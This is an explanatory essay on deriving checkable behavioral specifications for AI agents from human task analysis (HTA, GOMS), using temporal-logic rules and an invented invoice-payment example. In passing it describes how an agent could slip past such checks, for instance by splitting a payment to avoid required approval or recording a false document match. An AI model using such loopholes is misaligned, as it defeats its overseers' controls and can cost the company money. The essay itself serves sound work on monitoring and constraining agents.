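# Human task analysis as a source of behavioral specifications for AI agents

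## What task analysis is, and what makes a specification checkable

Task analysis is a family of methods for working out what people do, physically and mentally, to carry out a piece of work. It belongs to human factors (or ergonomics), the discipline that fits equipment, procedures and training to the people who use them. In *Task Analysis Methods*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues call it the best-known and most commonly used kind of method in that discipline. They quote Kirwan and Ainsworth's 1992 definition, under which a task analysis covers the actions, mental processes or both that an operator needs to reach a system's goal. The operator can be anyone whose work the analyst wants to understand, such as a pilot, a nurse or a cashier.

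AI agents now do a good deal of office and software work, and the people who deploy them need to state what counts as acceptable conduct, ideally so exactly that a program could check a record of the agent's actions against it. Task analysts have spent more than half a century describing how people do their jobs, and their descriptions might supply the rules. Three of their methods look like plausible candidates: hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which breaks a goal into subgoals; GOMS, which models what a skilled computer user knows; and cognitive work analysis (CWA), which describes the limits that work has to stay within.

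The analyst is usually a specialist who does not do the job being analyzed. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) advises consulting as many sources as possible: direct observation, walk-throughs, interviews with experts, manuals and operating procedures, performance records, accident data, and simulations. All of these have gaps. Observation may reveal little about the rare events that matter most, and the human contribution can be hard to find in logs and flight recordings that engineers designed for their own purposes. Annett recalls a case in which even skilled operators could not tell which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked certain sources of information showed that the operator was relying on the sound of the machinery rather than, as one might expect, the sight of the product. The analyst then reviews a draft of the analysis with designers,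 managers, supervisors, instructors and operators, who sometimes have different goals in mind or remember that events do not always happen in the standard way.

Annett distinguishes a description, which lists activities, from an analysis, which looks for the points where performance fails and proposes a remedy, such as training, a redesigned control, a changed procedure or more staff. He cites a 1998 survey by Ainsworth and Marshall of 30 task analyses in the defence industry. Nine served interface design, seven staffing, five the assessment of operability, two procurement and two training. Other analysts have used HTA to predict errors, for example in the handling of hazardous materials at nuclear plants. Annett also reprints an analysis of supermarket checkout work, whose margin notes record that some cashiers lack skill in asking customers whether they want help with packing, and that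 cashiers need more training in spotting forged banknotes.

None of these purposes requires judging a particular run of the work. A trainer can use an incomplete description because trainees ask questions and use common sense, but a program that compares a record with a rule can do neither. Still, task analysis and writing checks overlap. Annett tells analysts to ask what objective evidence will show that someone has attained each goal, which is close to what the writer of a check needs to know. He also holds that the basic unit of HTA applies equally to a human or a machine operator.

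### A short history

The systematic study of tasks began with manual labour. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, first published in 1911, Taylor (1919) told investigators to find 10 or 15 workers who were especially skilful at a job, preferably at different firms, and to study the exact series of elementary motions each made. The investigators then timed every motion with a stopwatch, discarded the slow and useless ones, and combined the quickest into a single series. This suited repetitive work such as shovelling and bricklaying. By the 1950s, automation had reduced the physical effort in many industrial jobs and raised the mental effort, so a list of motions captured less and less of what the worker contributed.

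John Annett and Keith Duncan published hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in 1967, after work on training people to run steel and petrochemical processes. They started from goals instead of motions, reasoning that people in complex jobs reach the same goal by different routes as circumstances change. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, notes that its inventors meant it only for determining training requirements and could not have foreseen its later use in interface design, error prediction and workload assessment.

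GOMS came out of research on computer use. John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, trace it to a 1983 book by Card, Moran and Newell, *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*. The name stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules, the four parts into which the model divides a user's knowledge of a task. It was meant to let designers estimate how long users would take to complete a procedure before anyone had built the system. John and Kieras put the aim for such models at about 80 per cent accuracy for less than 20 per cent of the effort of building and testing a prototype.

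CWA, by contrast, grew out of the study of accidents. According to Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011), Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø, a Danish national laboratory that was preparing for nuclear power, set out in the early 1960s to make reactor equipment reliable. The group found that accidents occurred even when the hardware was very reliable. Rasmussen reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of them, and the errors arose when workers met situations that designers had not anticipated and for which nobody could have written a procedure. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped had they known the actual state of the system. The group concluded that designers should show workers what the system permits and let them choose how to do the work. The method also spread beyond control rooms, and *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work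 Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) drew on years of studies in process plants, electronics workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies.

### Agents, traces and specifications

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that carries out a task by calling tools such as programs, databases, browsers or email. It uses the result of each call to choose the next one. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that this distinguishes agents from earlier software. People could specify earlier systems by the output they should give for an input. An agent changes things outside itself over many steps, so somebody must also decide what it may do, to which resources, on whose authority, and when control goes back to a person.

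A trace is a time-ordered record of actions, with their arguments and results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) represents each entry by the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. People also leave traces wherever software logs their work, but a phone call or a glance at a pile of paper leaves none.

A behavioral specification states which conduct a task requires, allows or forbids. Arora and colleagues sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. For an agent that reviews proposed changes to software, they let it read the changes freely, have it post comments only once a developer has acknowledged them, and forbid it to merge anything into the product. (Their own screening procedure then concludes that this job does not need an agent at all, and that a simpler arrangement would do.)

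A specification is checkable if a fixed procedure can decide from the trace and the state of the system, without anyone's judgement, whether the conduct met it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must make sure that the passenger has not already flown any part of it. *Soteria* turns this policy into a formula requiring that, in the trace, every call that cancels a reservation come after a call that checked the same reservation number for flown flights and found none. A short program can check this formula, but it can't check whether the agent treated the passenger with tact. Developers often use a second language model to judge questions of that kind, which is easy to set up but, as *Soteria* points out, offers no guarantee.

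Meeting the specification is also different from getting the job done. An agent can obey every rule and fail to obtain the refund the passenger was entitled to, or it can obtain the refund with an amount it made up. He et al. therefore count an execution as successful only if the outcome is the intended one and all the rules hold over the trace.

### False alarms, missed violations and the uses of a check

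A check can raise a false alarm by rejecting acceptable conduct, or miss a violation by accepting unacceptable conduct. Small changes to the airline formula can cause either error. If it did not require the test and the cancellation to have the same reservation number, an agent could test one booking, cancel another and pass. If it required the test to come immediately before the cancellation, an agent that looked up the fare in between would fail, though it had done nothing wrong.

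A specification can prescribe steps or set limits. A prescription lays down the route, so it tends to raise false alarms when there is more than one good route. A constraint limits the permitted actions or states but leaves the route open. In Naikar's account of CWA, such limits separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour while leaving workers many possible sequences and strategies. However, a constraint can miss violations, because it allows whatever the writer forgot to rule out. The language in which rules are written doesn't determine which kind they are. Elkoussy and Perez write theirs in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, which suits loose limits well. But they generate the rules for their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from one correct run of each task, down to the order and number of calls, so the result is close to a prescription.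 That is reasonable where the task allows only one procedure, but in an office where two good clerks work in different orders, rules generated this way would reject one clerk's work.

Developers can use a checkable specification in three ways, and Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules for all three. They grade a finished run by weighting each rule and subtracting the broken rules' share of the total weight from 1, so a run that breaks rules worth 3 of 12 points scores 0.75. They block actions that would break a rule by adding each proposed call to the trace so far and testing the result before the call runs. They also train a model by using the score as its reward.

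Blocking is technically the hardest of these because the decision has to come before the run is over. A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed can't be violated until the run ends, so it can only be used for grading or training. A monitor must also work out which particular things a rule's general terms refer to. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that, before allowing an action, links the terms of a written specification to the files and values that have appeared in the run.

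Errors also have different consequences in grading, blocking and training. A false alarm in grading produces a wrong mark that a reviewer can correct later, but in blocking it stops legitimate work. A missed violation is especially harmful in training, where it rewards the misconduct. Blocking can do harm even when the rule is right. When Elkoussy and Perez ended a run after repeated violations, four of their seven models did worse than under any other arrangement, because they had no chance to recover.

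### From observed work to better conduct

For task analysis to yield useful specifications, a chain of four links has to hold:

1. Someone observes the work, closely and often enough to see how people really do it.
2. An analyst describes it, including what experienced staff leave out when they talk about their own jobs.
3. Someone turns the description into checks that reject unacceptable conduct and let acceptable conduct through.
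4. Agents behave better when developers grade, block or train them with those checks.

Doing a later step well does not correct an error in an earlier one. For example, if the description of the task is wrong, even a flawless check enforces the wrong rule.

Recent research on agents has concentrated on the last two links. He and colleagues began with written policies and tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Their agents broke no rule, while competing methods reached at most 93 per cent conformance, and they completed tasks at an average of 1.7 times the rate of the best competitor. This is good evidence for the fourth link. However, conformance means that the formulas hold, and the monitor blocks any action that would break one, so the score would be perfect even if a formula misstated the airline's policy. To guard against this, He and colleagues went through the policies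 by hand, clause by clause, to check that a formula covered every rule about changing data that can be checked from a trace.

Elkoussy and Perez also report encouraging results on the fourth link. Training on their score raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 points on kinds of procedure the model had not practised. However, a script generated the procedures, and the tools were arithmetic functions with names like "tool_a", so the experiment does not test whether anyone can describe real work well enough.

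The source of the rules matters because a system that translates instructions into checks can only use what is written down. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents a system in which a language model reads an agent's instructions and extracts rules about the order of actions, their arguments and the output. The model is instructed to take only what the text directly states and to infer nothing. This is a sensible precaution against invented rules, but it means the checks omit anything the writer took for granted. Observing people at work might supply some of what is missing, which is the main reason to look at task analysis.

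### Two invented tasks

Two invented tasks, one from an office and one from software development, give the chain something concrete to work on.

In the first, an agent works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company. A supplier emails an invoice for 40 office chairs. The agent can read the mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records and the file of approved suppliers with their bank details, and it can enter payments in the company's payment program. It has to find the matching order and delivery record, compare items, quantities and prices across the three documents, and then either pay the supplier or pass the invoice to a member of staff with an explanation. Payments above a set amount need a manager's approval.

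The second takes place in a shared code repository, which stores every version of a program's source code and records who changed what. A dozen programmers use it to maintain a booking website. When one of them proposes a change, a server runs several thousand automated tests, each of which checks that a small part of the code gives the expected result. A test of the date calculations fails, and a programmer asks the agent to repair it. The agent can read all the files, search the history, edit code, run the tests and submit a change, which another programmer reviews before it joins the main version. The fault may be in the date code, in the test, or in the settings of the machine that runs it.

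## Hierarchical task analysis: turning a tree of goals into checks

An HTA is a tree with the goal of the whole task at the top and its subgoals below. The analyst writes a plan beside each group of subgoals, a short rule for when to pursue each of them. Plans are the part of the method closest to a behavioral specification, because they record order, conditions and choices.

### Operations, plans and the seven steps

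Each box in the tree stands for an operation, which Annett defines by four parts: a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback (the conditions that indicate success). The idea goes back to Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who in 1960 described purposeful behaviour as a loop of tests and actions. A person driving a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, hammers if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. Annett wants analysts to express each goal as a state of affairs, such as "the nail is flush".

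He distinguishes three main types of plan. In a fixed sequence, one operation follows another. In a selective rule, the circumstances decide which operation comes next. In a time-sharing plan, the worker pursues two or more goals at once. A set of teaching slides, *task models*, adds repeated steps, steps that wait for an event, and steps in any order. In its housework example, someone fetches the vacuum cleaner, fits the attachment, cleans the rooms and puts everything away, but empties the dust bag whenever it gets full. Emptying the bag is number 4 in the tree but may well happen during number 3, cleaning the rooms, because only the plans show the order.

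Annett's procedure has seven steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Agree with the people concerned on the goals and on how to measure success.
3. Choose the sources of information.
4. Collect the information and draft the tree, with the input, action and feedback of each operation.
5. Go over the draft with the same people, and return to step 4 until it has no more mistakes or omissions.
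6. Pick out the operations that matter for the purpose.
7. Propose explanations for poor performance, along with remedies, and test them if possible.

Steps 2 and 4 need particular care when writing checks. Annett warns that in step 2, people asked about success often name a method that operators use, when the analyst needs an outcome. In step 4, the operations under a goal must not overlap and must together cover everything the goal requires. The analyst should ask what might happen as well as what should happen.

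An analyst could keep dividing operations indefinitely, so the usual rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure (p × c) is acceptably low. Suppose a clerk fails to find a delivery record once in 50 invoices, at a cost of £5 in staff time. The expected loss is 10 pence per invoice, and the analyst can leave that operation undivided. If the clerk types a wrong account number once in 2,000 payments and the company loses £4,800 each time, the expected loss is £2.40 per payment, so it is worth dividing "enter the payment" into smaller operations.

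These estimates depend on who does the work. Annett notes that a training programme for novices needs far more detail than a redesign of equipment for experienced staff. This applies even more to AI agents. An agent may hardly ever mistype an account number but still fall for a fraudulent email that any clerk would have queried. An analyst who estimates p from the clerks' performance would then stop breaking down the task too early where the agent is weak.

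### The invoice task as a tree

Here is the task from the accounts department, with the supplier's invoice for 40 chairs, written as an HTA:

```
0. Settle a supplier's invoice
   Plan 0: do 1, then 2, then 3. If the supplier is approved and
   the documents agree, do 4. Otherwise do 5.

   1. Collect the documents
      Plan 1: do 1.1, then 1.2 and 1.3 in any order.
      1.1 Open the invoice
      1.2 Find the purchase order
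      1.3 Find the delivery record

   2. Look up the supplier in the approved file

   3. Compare the documents
      Plan 3: repeat 3.1 for each line of the invoice, then do 3.2.
      3.1 Compare the item, quantity and price
      3.2 Record whether everything agrees

   4. Pay the supplier
      Plan 4: if the total is above the limit, do 4.1 and 4.2 at the
      same time. If the manager refuses or a correction arrives, do 5.
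      Otherwise do 4.3.
      4.1 Get the manager's approval
      4.2 Watch the mailbox for a correction from the supplier
      4.3 Enter the payment

   5. Pass the invoice to a member of staff, with an explanation
```

Annett also gives a compact notation for plans, with `>` for a sequence, `/` for either-or, `+` for operations in parallel, and `:` where timing and order are not critical. Plan 0 becomes `1>2>3>4/5`. This notation is easier to translate into rules than English sentences, though it leaves out the conditions. In *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, Huddlestone and Stanton identify several features of the conventional diagrams and text that can make an HTA hard to read or construct. Ambiguity is a bigger problem for a program than for a trainee, and some researchers use formal languages for task models to remove it.

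### From plans to checks

The formulas below are written in temporal logic. G means "at every point in the trace", F means "now or later", and O means "now or earlier". The arrow → means "if ... then", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". Each formula applies to one invoice at a time, and "match" stands for an entry in which operation 3.2 recorded that everything agreed.

| Kind of plan | Where it occurs | Check in words | Formula |
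|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 2 and 3 before 4 | Every payment has an earlier supplier check and an earlier successful match | G(pay → O supplier_ok ∧ O match) |
| Condition | 4.1 before 4.3 | Every payment on an invoice above the limit has an earlier approval | G(pay ∧ above_limit → O approval) |
| Choice | 4 or 5 | Every invoice the agent opens leads to a payment or a handover to staff | G(open → F(pay ∨ handover)) |
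| Any order | 1.2 and 1.3 | Every match has an earlier order and an earlier delivery record | G(match → O order ∧ O delivery) |
| Parallel | 4.1 with 4.2 | The agent looked in the mailbox during the hour before any payment above the limit | G(pay ∧ above_limit → O[1 hour] mailbox) |
| Repetition | 3.1 | Every match has an earlier comparison of each line n | G(match → O compare(n)), for every n |

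Several of these follow patterns in Declare, a language for writing rules about business processes. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) extends Declare with conditions on data and time. Its "correlation condition" relates the data of two events, so a rule can require that a payment and a match concern the same invoice. Its time conditions make the mailbox rule possible. That rule only approximates the plan, because a trace is a single sequence of events and can't show an agent attending to two things at once.

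The choice rule is also looser than the plan. A strict either-or would forbid the agent to hand over an invoice and later pay it, but the agent should do both if a colleague resolves the discrepancy and sends the invoice back. The choice rule governs when a case may end, which *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models* (2015) calls a "termination constraint".

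A rule can also hold because it never applied. If the chairs cost £4,800 and the limit is £5,000, the approval rule correctly holds "vacuously", as the standard term has it. But suppose an invoice is for £6,000 and the agent enters two payments of £3,000. If the rule writer defined "above_limit" by the size of the payment, the rule again never applies, and the agent has avoided needing the manager's approval. The definition has to refer to the invoice total. The algorithm of Burattin and colleagues lists the events that fulfilled each rule as well as those that broke it, so a reviewer can at least see which rules never applied.

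### Three traces and two readings of the tree

Consider three short traces for the £4,800 invoice.

In **Trace A**, the agent opens the invoice, finds the order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier, compares the documents, records that they agree, and enters the payment.

**Trace B.** The agent opens the invoice, finds the delivery record and then the order, compares the documents, and records that they agree. It then looks up the supplier, who is on the approved list, and enters the payment.

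**Trace C.** The agent does everything as in trace A, but the payment program is slow and returns no answer. The agent enters the payment again, and both payments go through.

How a check treats these depends on whether it takes the tree as a complete list of permitted conduct. Burattin and colleagues call step-by-step process models "closed" because they forbid whatever they leave out, and Declare models "open" because they permit whatever breaks no rule. An HTA doesn't specify which reading applies. Annett requires operations to be exhaustive, meaning that they must completely define the goal above them, but this doesn't rule out a worker doing other things along the way.

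| Trace | Closed: only the listed actions, in the planned order | Open: anything that satisfies the six rules |
|---|---|---|
| A, compliant | Accepts | Accepts |
| B, harmlessly reordered | Rejects (false alarm) | Accepts |
| C, paid twice | Rejects | Accepts (missed violation) |

Under the closed reading, trace B fails because Plan 0 puts the supplier check before the comparison. An agent that opened last month's invoice to work out an abbreviation would also fail. *Task models* parses a list of household actions against a tree, much as one parses a sentence with a grammar, and a program could do the same with an agent's trace. But the grammar would have to include every acceptable way of doing the job.

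The open reading misses the second payment because, by then, the first rule in the table can no longer be broken. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four states a rule can be in during a run: holding for now, holding permanently, broken for now and broken permanently. Before the supplier check and the match, the first rule holds only for now, since a premature payment would break it. Once both are in the trace, it holds permanently, so paying that invoice again can't break it.

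Records from a real company suggest how much variety a closed check would face. *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019) is a public dataset of purchasing records from a multinational paint manufacturer. It covers 251,734 order lines, each of which is one item on a purchase order. In *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019) counted 11,973 different event sequences in the dataset. In the largest group of order lines, the invoice may arrive before the goods, but the company withholds payment until the goods have arrived and the values match.

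Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, tested that group with a few rules about what must precede each payment. The group contained 8,591 different sequences, yet 96.8 per cent of the completed lines complied. This is encouraging for the third link of the chain, from description to check, because a few rules about order can accommodate thousands of ways of doing the work. However, nobody had independently established which payments were improper, so we can't tell from this figure how many false alarms or missed violations the rules produced.

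Some of the reported violations may be false alarms. Only 43.7 per cent of completed service purchases complied, and 53 per cent had at least one event whose value differed from the original order's. Porter and colleagues suggest that staff may have confused unit prices with totals. Rent is another possible source of mismatches. According to the dataset's description, a single order line for a year's rent has 12 receipts and 12 invoices, each for a twelfth of the amount. A rule that compared each invoice with the full value of the order would reject these ordinary payments.

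### Adding prohibitions and marking the orderings that matter

HTA tends to leave out prohibitions, such as a line in the invoice tree against paying twice. Annett describes HTA as providing "the recipe for getting something done", and a cook who reads "add the salt" doesn't need to be told not to add it again. Analysts start from the goal and ask what achieves it. The people they interview and observe avoid many harmful actions without thinking of them, so those actions seldom come up. The stopping rule also makes prohibitions less likely to be included, because an error that clerks almost never make has a low p × c.

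One remedy is to ask "what might happen?" systematically. Annett mentions Baber and Stanton's Task Analysis for Error Identification, a method for designing consumer products that tolerate mistakes. The designer combines an HTA of what the user does with a diagram of the product's possible states, then looks for moves into undesirable or hazardous states.

The same approach works for the invoice. Say that an invoice can be newly received, awaiting approval, ready to pay, paid, or with a member of staff, and that the agent has six tools: four for reading records, one for messages to staff and one for payments. That makes 30 combinations of state and tool. Reading is harmless in all five states, and so, more or less, is writing to a colleague. Entering a payment is right only when the invoice is ready to pay, and the other four states each yield a prohibition. The one for "paid" is the missing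 rule against a second payment:

G(pay → ¬Y O pay)

Here Y means "at the step before", so the formula forbids a second payment for the same invoice. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) has similar rules for purchase orders, under which staff can close an order at most once and can't cancel it after that.

This reading is closed for payments and open for everything else. It accepts traces A and B and rejects trace C, as long as the monitor counts the first request as a payment even though no answer came back. This seems to me the most promising way to use an HTA for checking, because there are usually far fewer tools that can do damage than routes through a task.

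The combinations don't cover everything. An agent could pay the right amount at the right moment into an account given in a fraudulent email, so another rule must require payment to the account on file. The tree also doesn't specify who does what. Porter and colleagues found that some users at the paint company performed more than one of the cross-checks before payment, which weakens the protection even when every step happens in the correct order. The corresponding rule for the agent is that an approval counts only if it comes from the manager's own account.

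Prohibitions can also raise false alarms. For one of the company's suppliers, Porter and colleagues found cases in which someone cancelled an invoice more than 120 days after the company had paid it, then entered a new invoice and cleared it within minutes. They suspect these were harmless corrections of price or quantity, but the system recorded no reason. A flat rule against second payments would reject all of these cases. A better rule would allow a second payment if the trace shows that the supplier returned or credited the first, but the company would have to record those returns and credits.

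The analyst must also decide which orderings to enforce, since it is easy to write down the order one clerk happened to use even if the task doesn't require it. For every > in a plan, the analyst can ask what would go wrong if the two operations changed places. If the agent pays before comparing the documents, the money may be gone. Comparing the documents before looking up the supplier does no harm, so Plan 0 should have a colon there instead of >. The paint company similarly let invoices arrive before goods, and Porter and colleagues accept that order as long as someone lifts the block on payment after the goods arrive and before the invoice clears.

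Software can't make these decisions from the tree alone. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) presents a systematic translation of step-by-step workflow models into temporal-logic rules. But a faithful translation of this kind preserves the order of the steps even where that order was accidental, and so makes it a requirement.

Finally, the analyst can add rules that apply to the agent only once another rule is permanently broken. De Giacomo and colleagues call these compensation constraints. For instance, if the agent has paid twice, it must tell a member of staff.

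### What feedback adds

The rules so far mostly concern actions, but Annett's operations also have feedback, and he thinks analysts neglect it. He puts this down partly to the habit of writing "do x" instead of "achieve state x", which makes it easy to assume that whoever does x will succeed. For a check, feedback supplies a test of whether each operation achieved its goal:

- **Find the purchase order (1.2).** The order has the number printed on the invoice and names the same supplier.
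- **Compare the documents (3).** A separate program repeats the comparison on the stored documents and gets the same result.
- **Enter the payment (4.3).** The payment program shows exactly one payment for the invoice, for the right amount, to the account on file.
- **Pass the invoice to staff (5).** The invoice and the explanation are in a named person's queue.

Tests like these reduce false alarms because they don't depend on how the agent reaches the goal. The same test applies whether the agent finds the order by its number, by the supplier's name or by searching for chairs. They also catch failures that a list of actions wouldn't show, such as a payment request that the program refused.

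The test has to be independent of the agent. *Human Tool* (2026) includes a prompt with a step called "Hierarchical Task Analysis", in which a language model divides a goal into tasks and subtasks, marks which ones need the user, and lists completed tasks with a "concrete outcome" for each. The list is useful to the user, but the model writes the outcomes itself. The agent also writes the "match" entry in the six rules. If it misreads 14 chairs as 40 and records that everything agrees, all six rules can hold while the company pays for 26 chairs it never received.

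A check can also mislead if it runs before the result is recorded. In trace C, an agent that followed the pattern of the nail would have checked the payment program for the payment before trying again. This works if the program updates its records immediately. If it posts payments overnight, the agent would find nothing, conclude that the first attempt had failed, and pay again. Annett describes the same problem in process plants, where an operator lowers the temperature of a vessel and learns the effect on the product only from a later laboratory test. The plan therefore needs a branch for an unknown result, in which the agent waits or hands the invoice to a colleague.

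Some operations have no feedback that a program can read. A clerk comparing an invoice with a delivery note may stop when the match "looks right", and if the note is a scan with a handwritten correction, repeating the comparison means interpreting the note again. The check can still require that a comparison took place before the payment, but deciding whether the comparison was correct takes judgement.

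## GOMS: turning a skilled user's methods into rules

The invoice tree in the previous section stops at operations such as "enter the payment", which is roughly where GOMS starts. GOMS describes what a practised person knows about doing a task on a particular computer, often down to single keystrokes. Where there are several ways to do something, it also includes a rule for which one the person will pick.

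### Four parts and four variants

A goal is what the user has to accomplish. An operator is an action, such as a movement, a perception or a thought, that serves a goal. A method is a sequence of operators and subgoals that achieves a goal, and a selection rule determines which method to use when more than one would work. John and Kieras give the example of deleting a phrase from a document. The user can mark the phrase with the mouse and press the delete key once, or put the cursor at its end and press the key once per character. One user's selection rule might be to mark phrases of more than eight characters and to delete shorter ones character by character.

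Whether something counts as a goal or an operator depends only on how finely the analyst wants to describe the work. For example, "delete the phrase" is an operator unless the analyst supplies a method for it, which makes it a goal. The analyst also assumes that an operator takes the same time regardless of what came before it, so the times can be added together.

The original form of GOMS, by Card, Moran and Newell, is an outline of goals and methods with conditions beside the steps. It predicts the sequence of operators and the time they take. The Keystroke-Level Model (KLM) drops the selection rules. The analyst chooses the method, lists its keystrokes, mouse movements and pauses for thought, and adds up standard times for them. NGOMSL ("natural GOMS language") sets out the methods as numbered steps in structured English, and also predicts how long they take to learn. CPM-GOMS allows for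 people doing several things at once. The analyst charts perceptual, mental and motor operators, many of them lasting a twentieth of a second. The total time is the length of the "critical path", the longest chain of operators in which each depends on the one before. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes KLM as the simplest form and CPM-GOMS as the most complex.

### Entering one invoice line

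Suppose the payment program has a form for recording each line of an invoice, with fields for the item code, the quantity and the unit price. The purchase order appears beside the form, and a button copies a selected order line into it. Here are a clerk's methods, in a notation close to NGOMSL:

```
Selection rule for goal: enter an invoice line
   If the invoice line agrees with the order line,
      accomplish goal: copy the line.
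   If it does not agree,
      accomplish goal: type the line.
```

Method for goal: copy the line
   Step 1. Click the line in the order.
   Step 2. Click the "Copy" button.
   Step 3. Return with goal accomplished.

Method for goal: type the line
   Step 1. Type the item code and press Tab.
   Step 2. Type the quantity and press Tab.
   Step 3. Type the unit price and press Enter.
   Step 4. Return with goal accomplished.
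```

The line is for 40 chairs at £120 each, the item code has six digits, and the clerk's hands start on the keyboard. KLM then gives these times:

| Method | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Type the line | 3 mental preparations at 1.35 s, 14 keystrokes at 0.28 s | 7.97 s |
| Copy the line | 1 hand movement to the mouse at 0.52 s, 2 mental preparations at 1.35 s, 2 pointer movements at 1.10 s, 2 clicks at 0.20 s | 5.82 s |

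Most of the operator times are the standard ones John and Kieras use. The 0.52 seconds, from *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978), is one secretary's average time for moving a hand to the keyboard.

The KLM total for copying is about two seconds lower than for typing, but it leaves out the time the clerk needs to confirm that the two lines agree, because KLM takes the method as given. Card's secretary averaged 1.01 seconds per mental comparison. Comparing the code, the quantity and the price would bring copying to 8.85 seconds, which is slower than typing. On these figures, a clerk in a hurry would finish fastest by copying the line without comparing anything, and a check should catch that shortcut.

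### What a specification can take from the model

The selection rule makes two statements, and breaking them has very different consequences. If the invoice charges for 45 chairs and the clerk copies an order line for 40, the form hides the discrepancy that the whole procedure exists to find. If the clerk types a line that could have been copied, the company loses a few seconds at most. Only the first of these belongs in a behavioral specification:

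G(copy(n) → O agree(n))

This allows line n to be copied only if an earlier entry records that a separate program found that line n agrees with the order. The converse rule, that the clerk must copy every line that agrees with the order, would raise a false alarm for every correctly typed line.

John and Kieras's rule about eight characters concerns only speed. An analyst who wants checks therefore has to ask, for each selection rule, what would go wrong if the user picked the other method, much as they would ask what problems swapping two operations in an HTA would cause.

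Sometimes a feedback test like those for the HTA makes the selection rule unnecessary. An agent with a tool for writing to the payment program would record the line in one call, without typing or copying anything on a form, and the test would only need to compare the recorded line with the invoice.

The whole GOMS model could also serve as the check, since NGOMSL is so close to a program, but like the closed reading of an HTA, it would reject every acceptable route that it doesn't predict. A GOMS model in what John and Kieras call program form takes the particulars of a case, such as a specific invoice line and order line, and yields the operators that a skilled user would carry out. Another program could then compare the agent's trace with those operators. How often this check would reject an acceptable route depends on how well the selection rules predict what competent people do.

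### The text-editing experiments

Card, Moran and Newell recorded four employees of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center as they worked on an 11-page memo with 73 corrections marked in red pen. All four had used the text editor daily for at least a year. The computer logged the time of each keystroke, and two cameras showed what the users were doing and where they were looking. There were five sessions, because one person worked on two terminals. In two of the sessions, the users only had to find each marked line and put an asterisk at its start.

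Every user had a favourite method. From that alone, Card could predict about 68 per cent of the choices of how to reach the next line and 84 per cent of the choices of editing command. With two to four rules for each user, he correctly predicted 300 of the 334 choices of how to reach a line, or about 90 per cent. He wrote the rules after looking at these same choices, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new sessions.

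If the rules had been used as checks, they would have rejected the other 34 choices. Nearly all of those rejections would have been false alarms, because any of the methods could take the user to the right line. One false alarm in every ten choices is a lot for an agent that makes dozens of choices in a task.

The rules also don't carry over well from one person or machine to another. One way to reach a line was to step down the text a line at a time. On a slow terminal that printed on paper, both users stopped using this method once the next correction was three lines away. On a faster display, two users used it until the distance was five lines, and a third until it was ten. The third user was one of the two who had worked on the slow terminal. Card's rules evidently describe users' habits and the speed of their equipment, so an analyst who copied them into a specification would be giving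 an agent limits that came from a 1970s printing terminal.

Card then studied one session in detail, by a secretary who had used the editor for about two years. He estimated the operator times from half of the pages and predicted the times for the other half. The typical error for a single edit was about 30 per cent, and models with one operator and with more than a dozen were about equally accurate on the new pages. From the 30 per cent figure, Card calculated that the error over the whole manuscript would be about 4 per cent, because the overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel. He did not test this on further manuscripts.

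Both percentages also exclude mistakes. The secretary made and corrected at least one error in 25 of the 70 edits that Card analysed. His averages imply that errors and their correction took about 26 per cent of her editing time, even though she typed 103 words a minute and knew the program well. Card and colleagues therefore call the GOMS model a complete description only of error-free behaviour. Card thought it could be extended to most error handling, because skilled users correct most of their slips by routine.

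Leaving out errors matters more for checking an agent's behavior than it did for predicting times. An agent that enters the wrong quantity and corrects it before saving has behaved acceptably, but a model without errors doesn't include the correction. Such a model also has no rule for what to do when the payment program returns no answer, the situation in which the agent in trace C paid twice.

### Project Ernestine

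The largest field test of GOMS took place at New England Telephone, which was thinking of buying new workstations for the telephonists who connected collect calls, calling-card calls and others that callers could not complete alone. Each second saved on the average call was worth about $3 million a year. Gray, John and Atwood (1993), in *Project Ernestine*, used CPM-GOMS to model 15 kinds of call on the old and new workstations. For the old workstations, they filmed experienced telephonists handling scripted calls. They modeled the new ones from the manufacturer's procedures and estimates of response times, without observing any users.

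The variant mattered because telephonists listen, read and type at the same time. When Gray and colleagues added up the durations of the operators in a calling-card call, they got 17.85 seconds, but the filmed call had taken 13 seconds.

Meanwhile, the company put 24 telephonists on each workstation for four months, and the final analysis covered 72,390 calls. The models predicted that the average call would take 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation. The measured difference was 0.65 seconds, which would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. A simpler estimate, which subtracted the time saved by using fewer keystrokes and displaying a full screen faster, had predicted that the new workstation would be 18.6 per cent faster.

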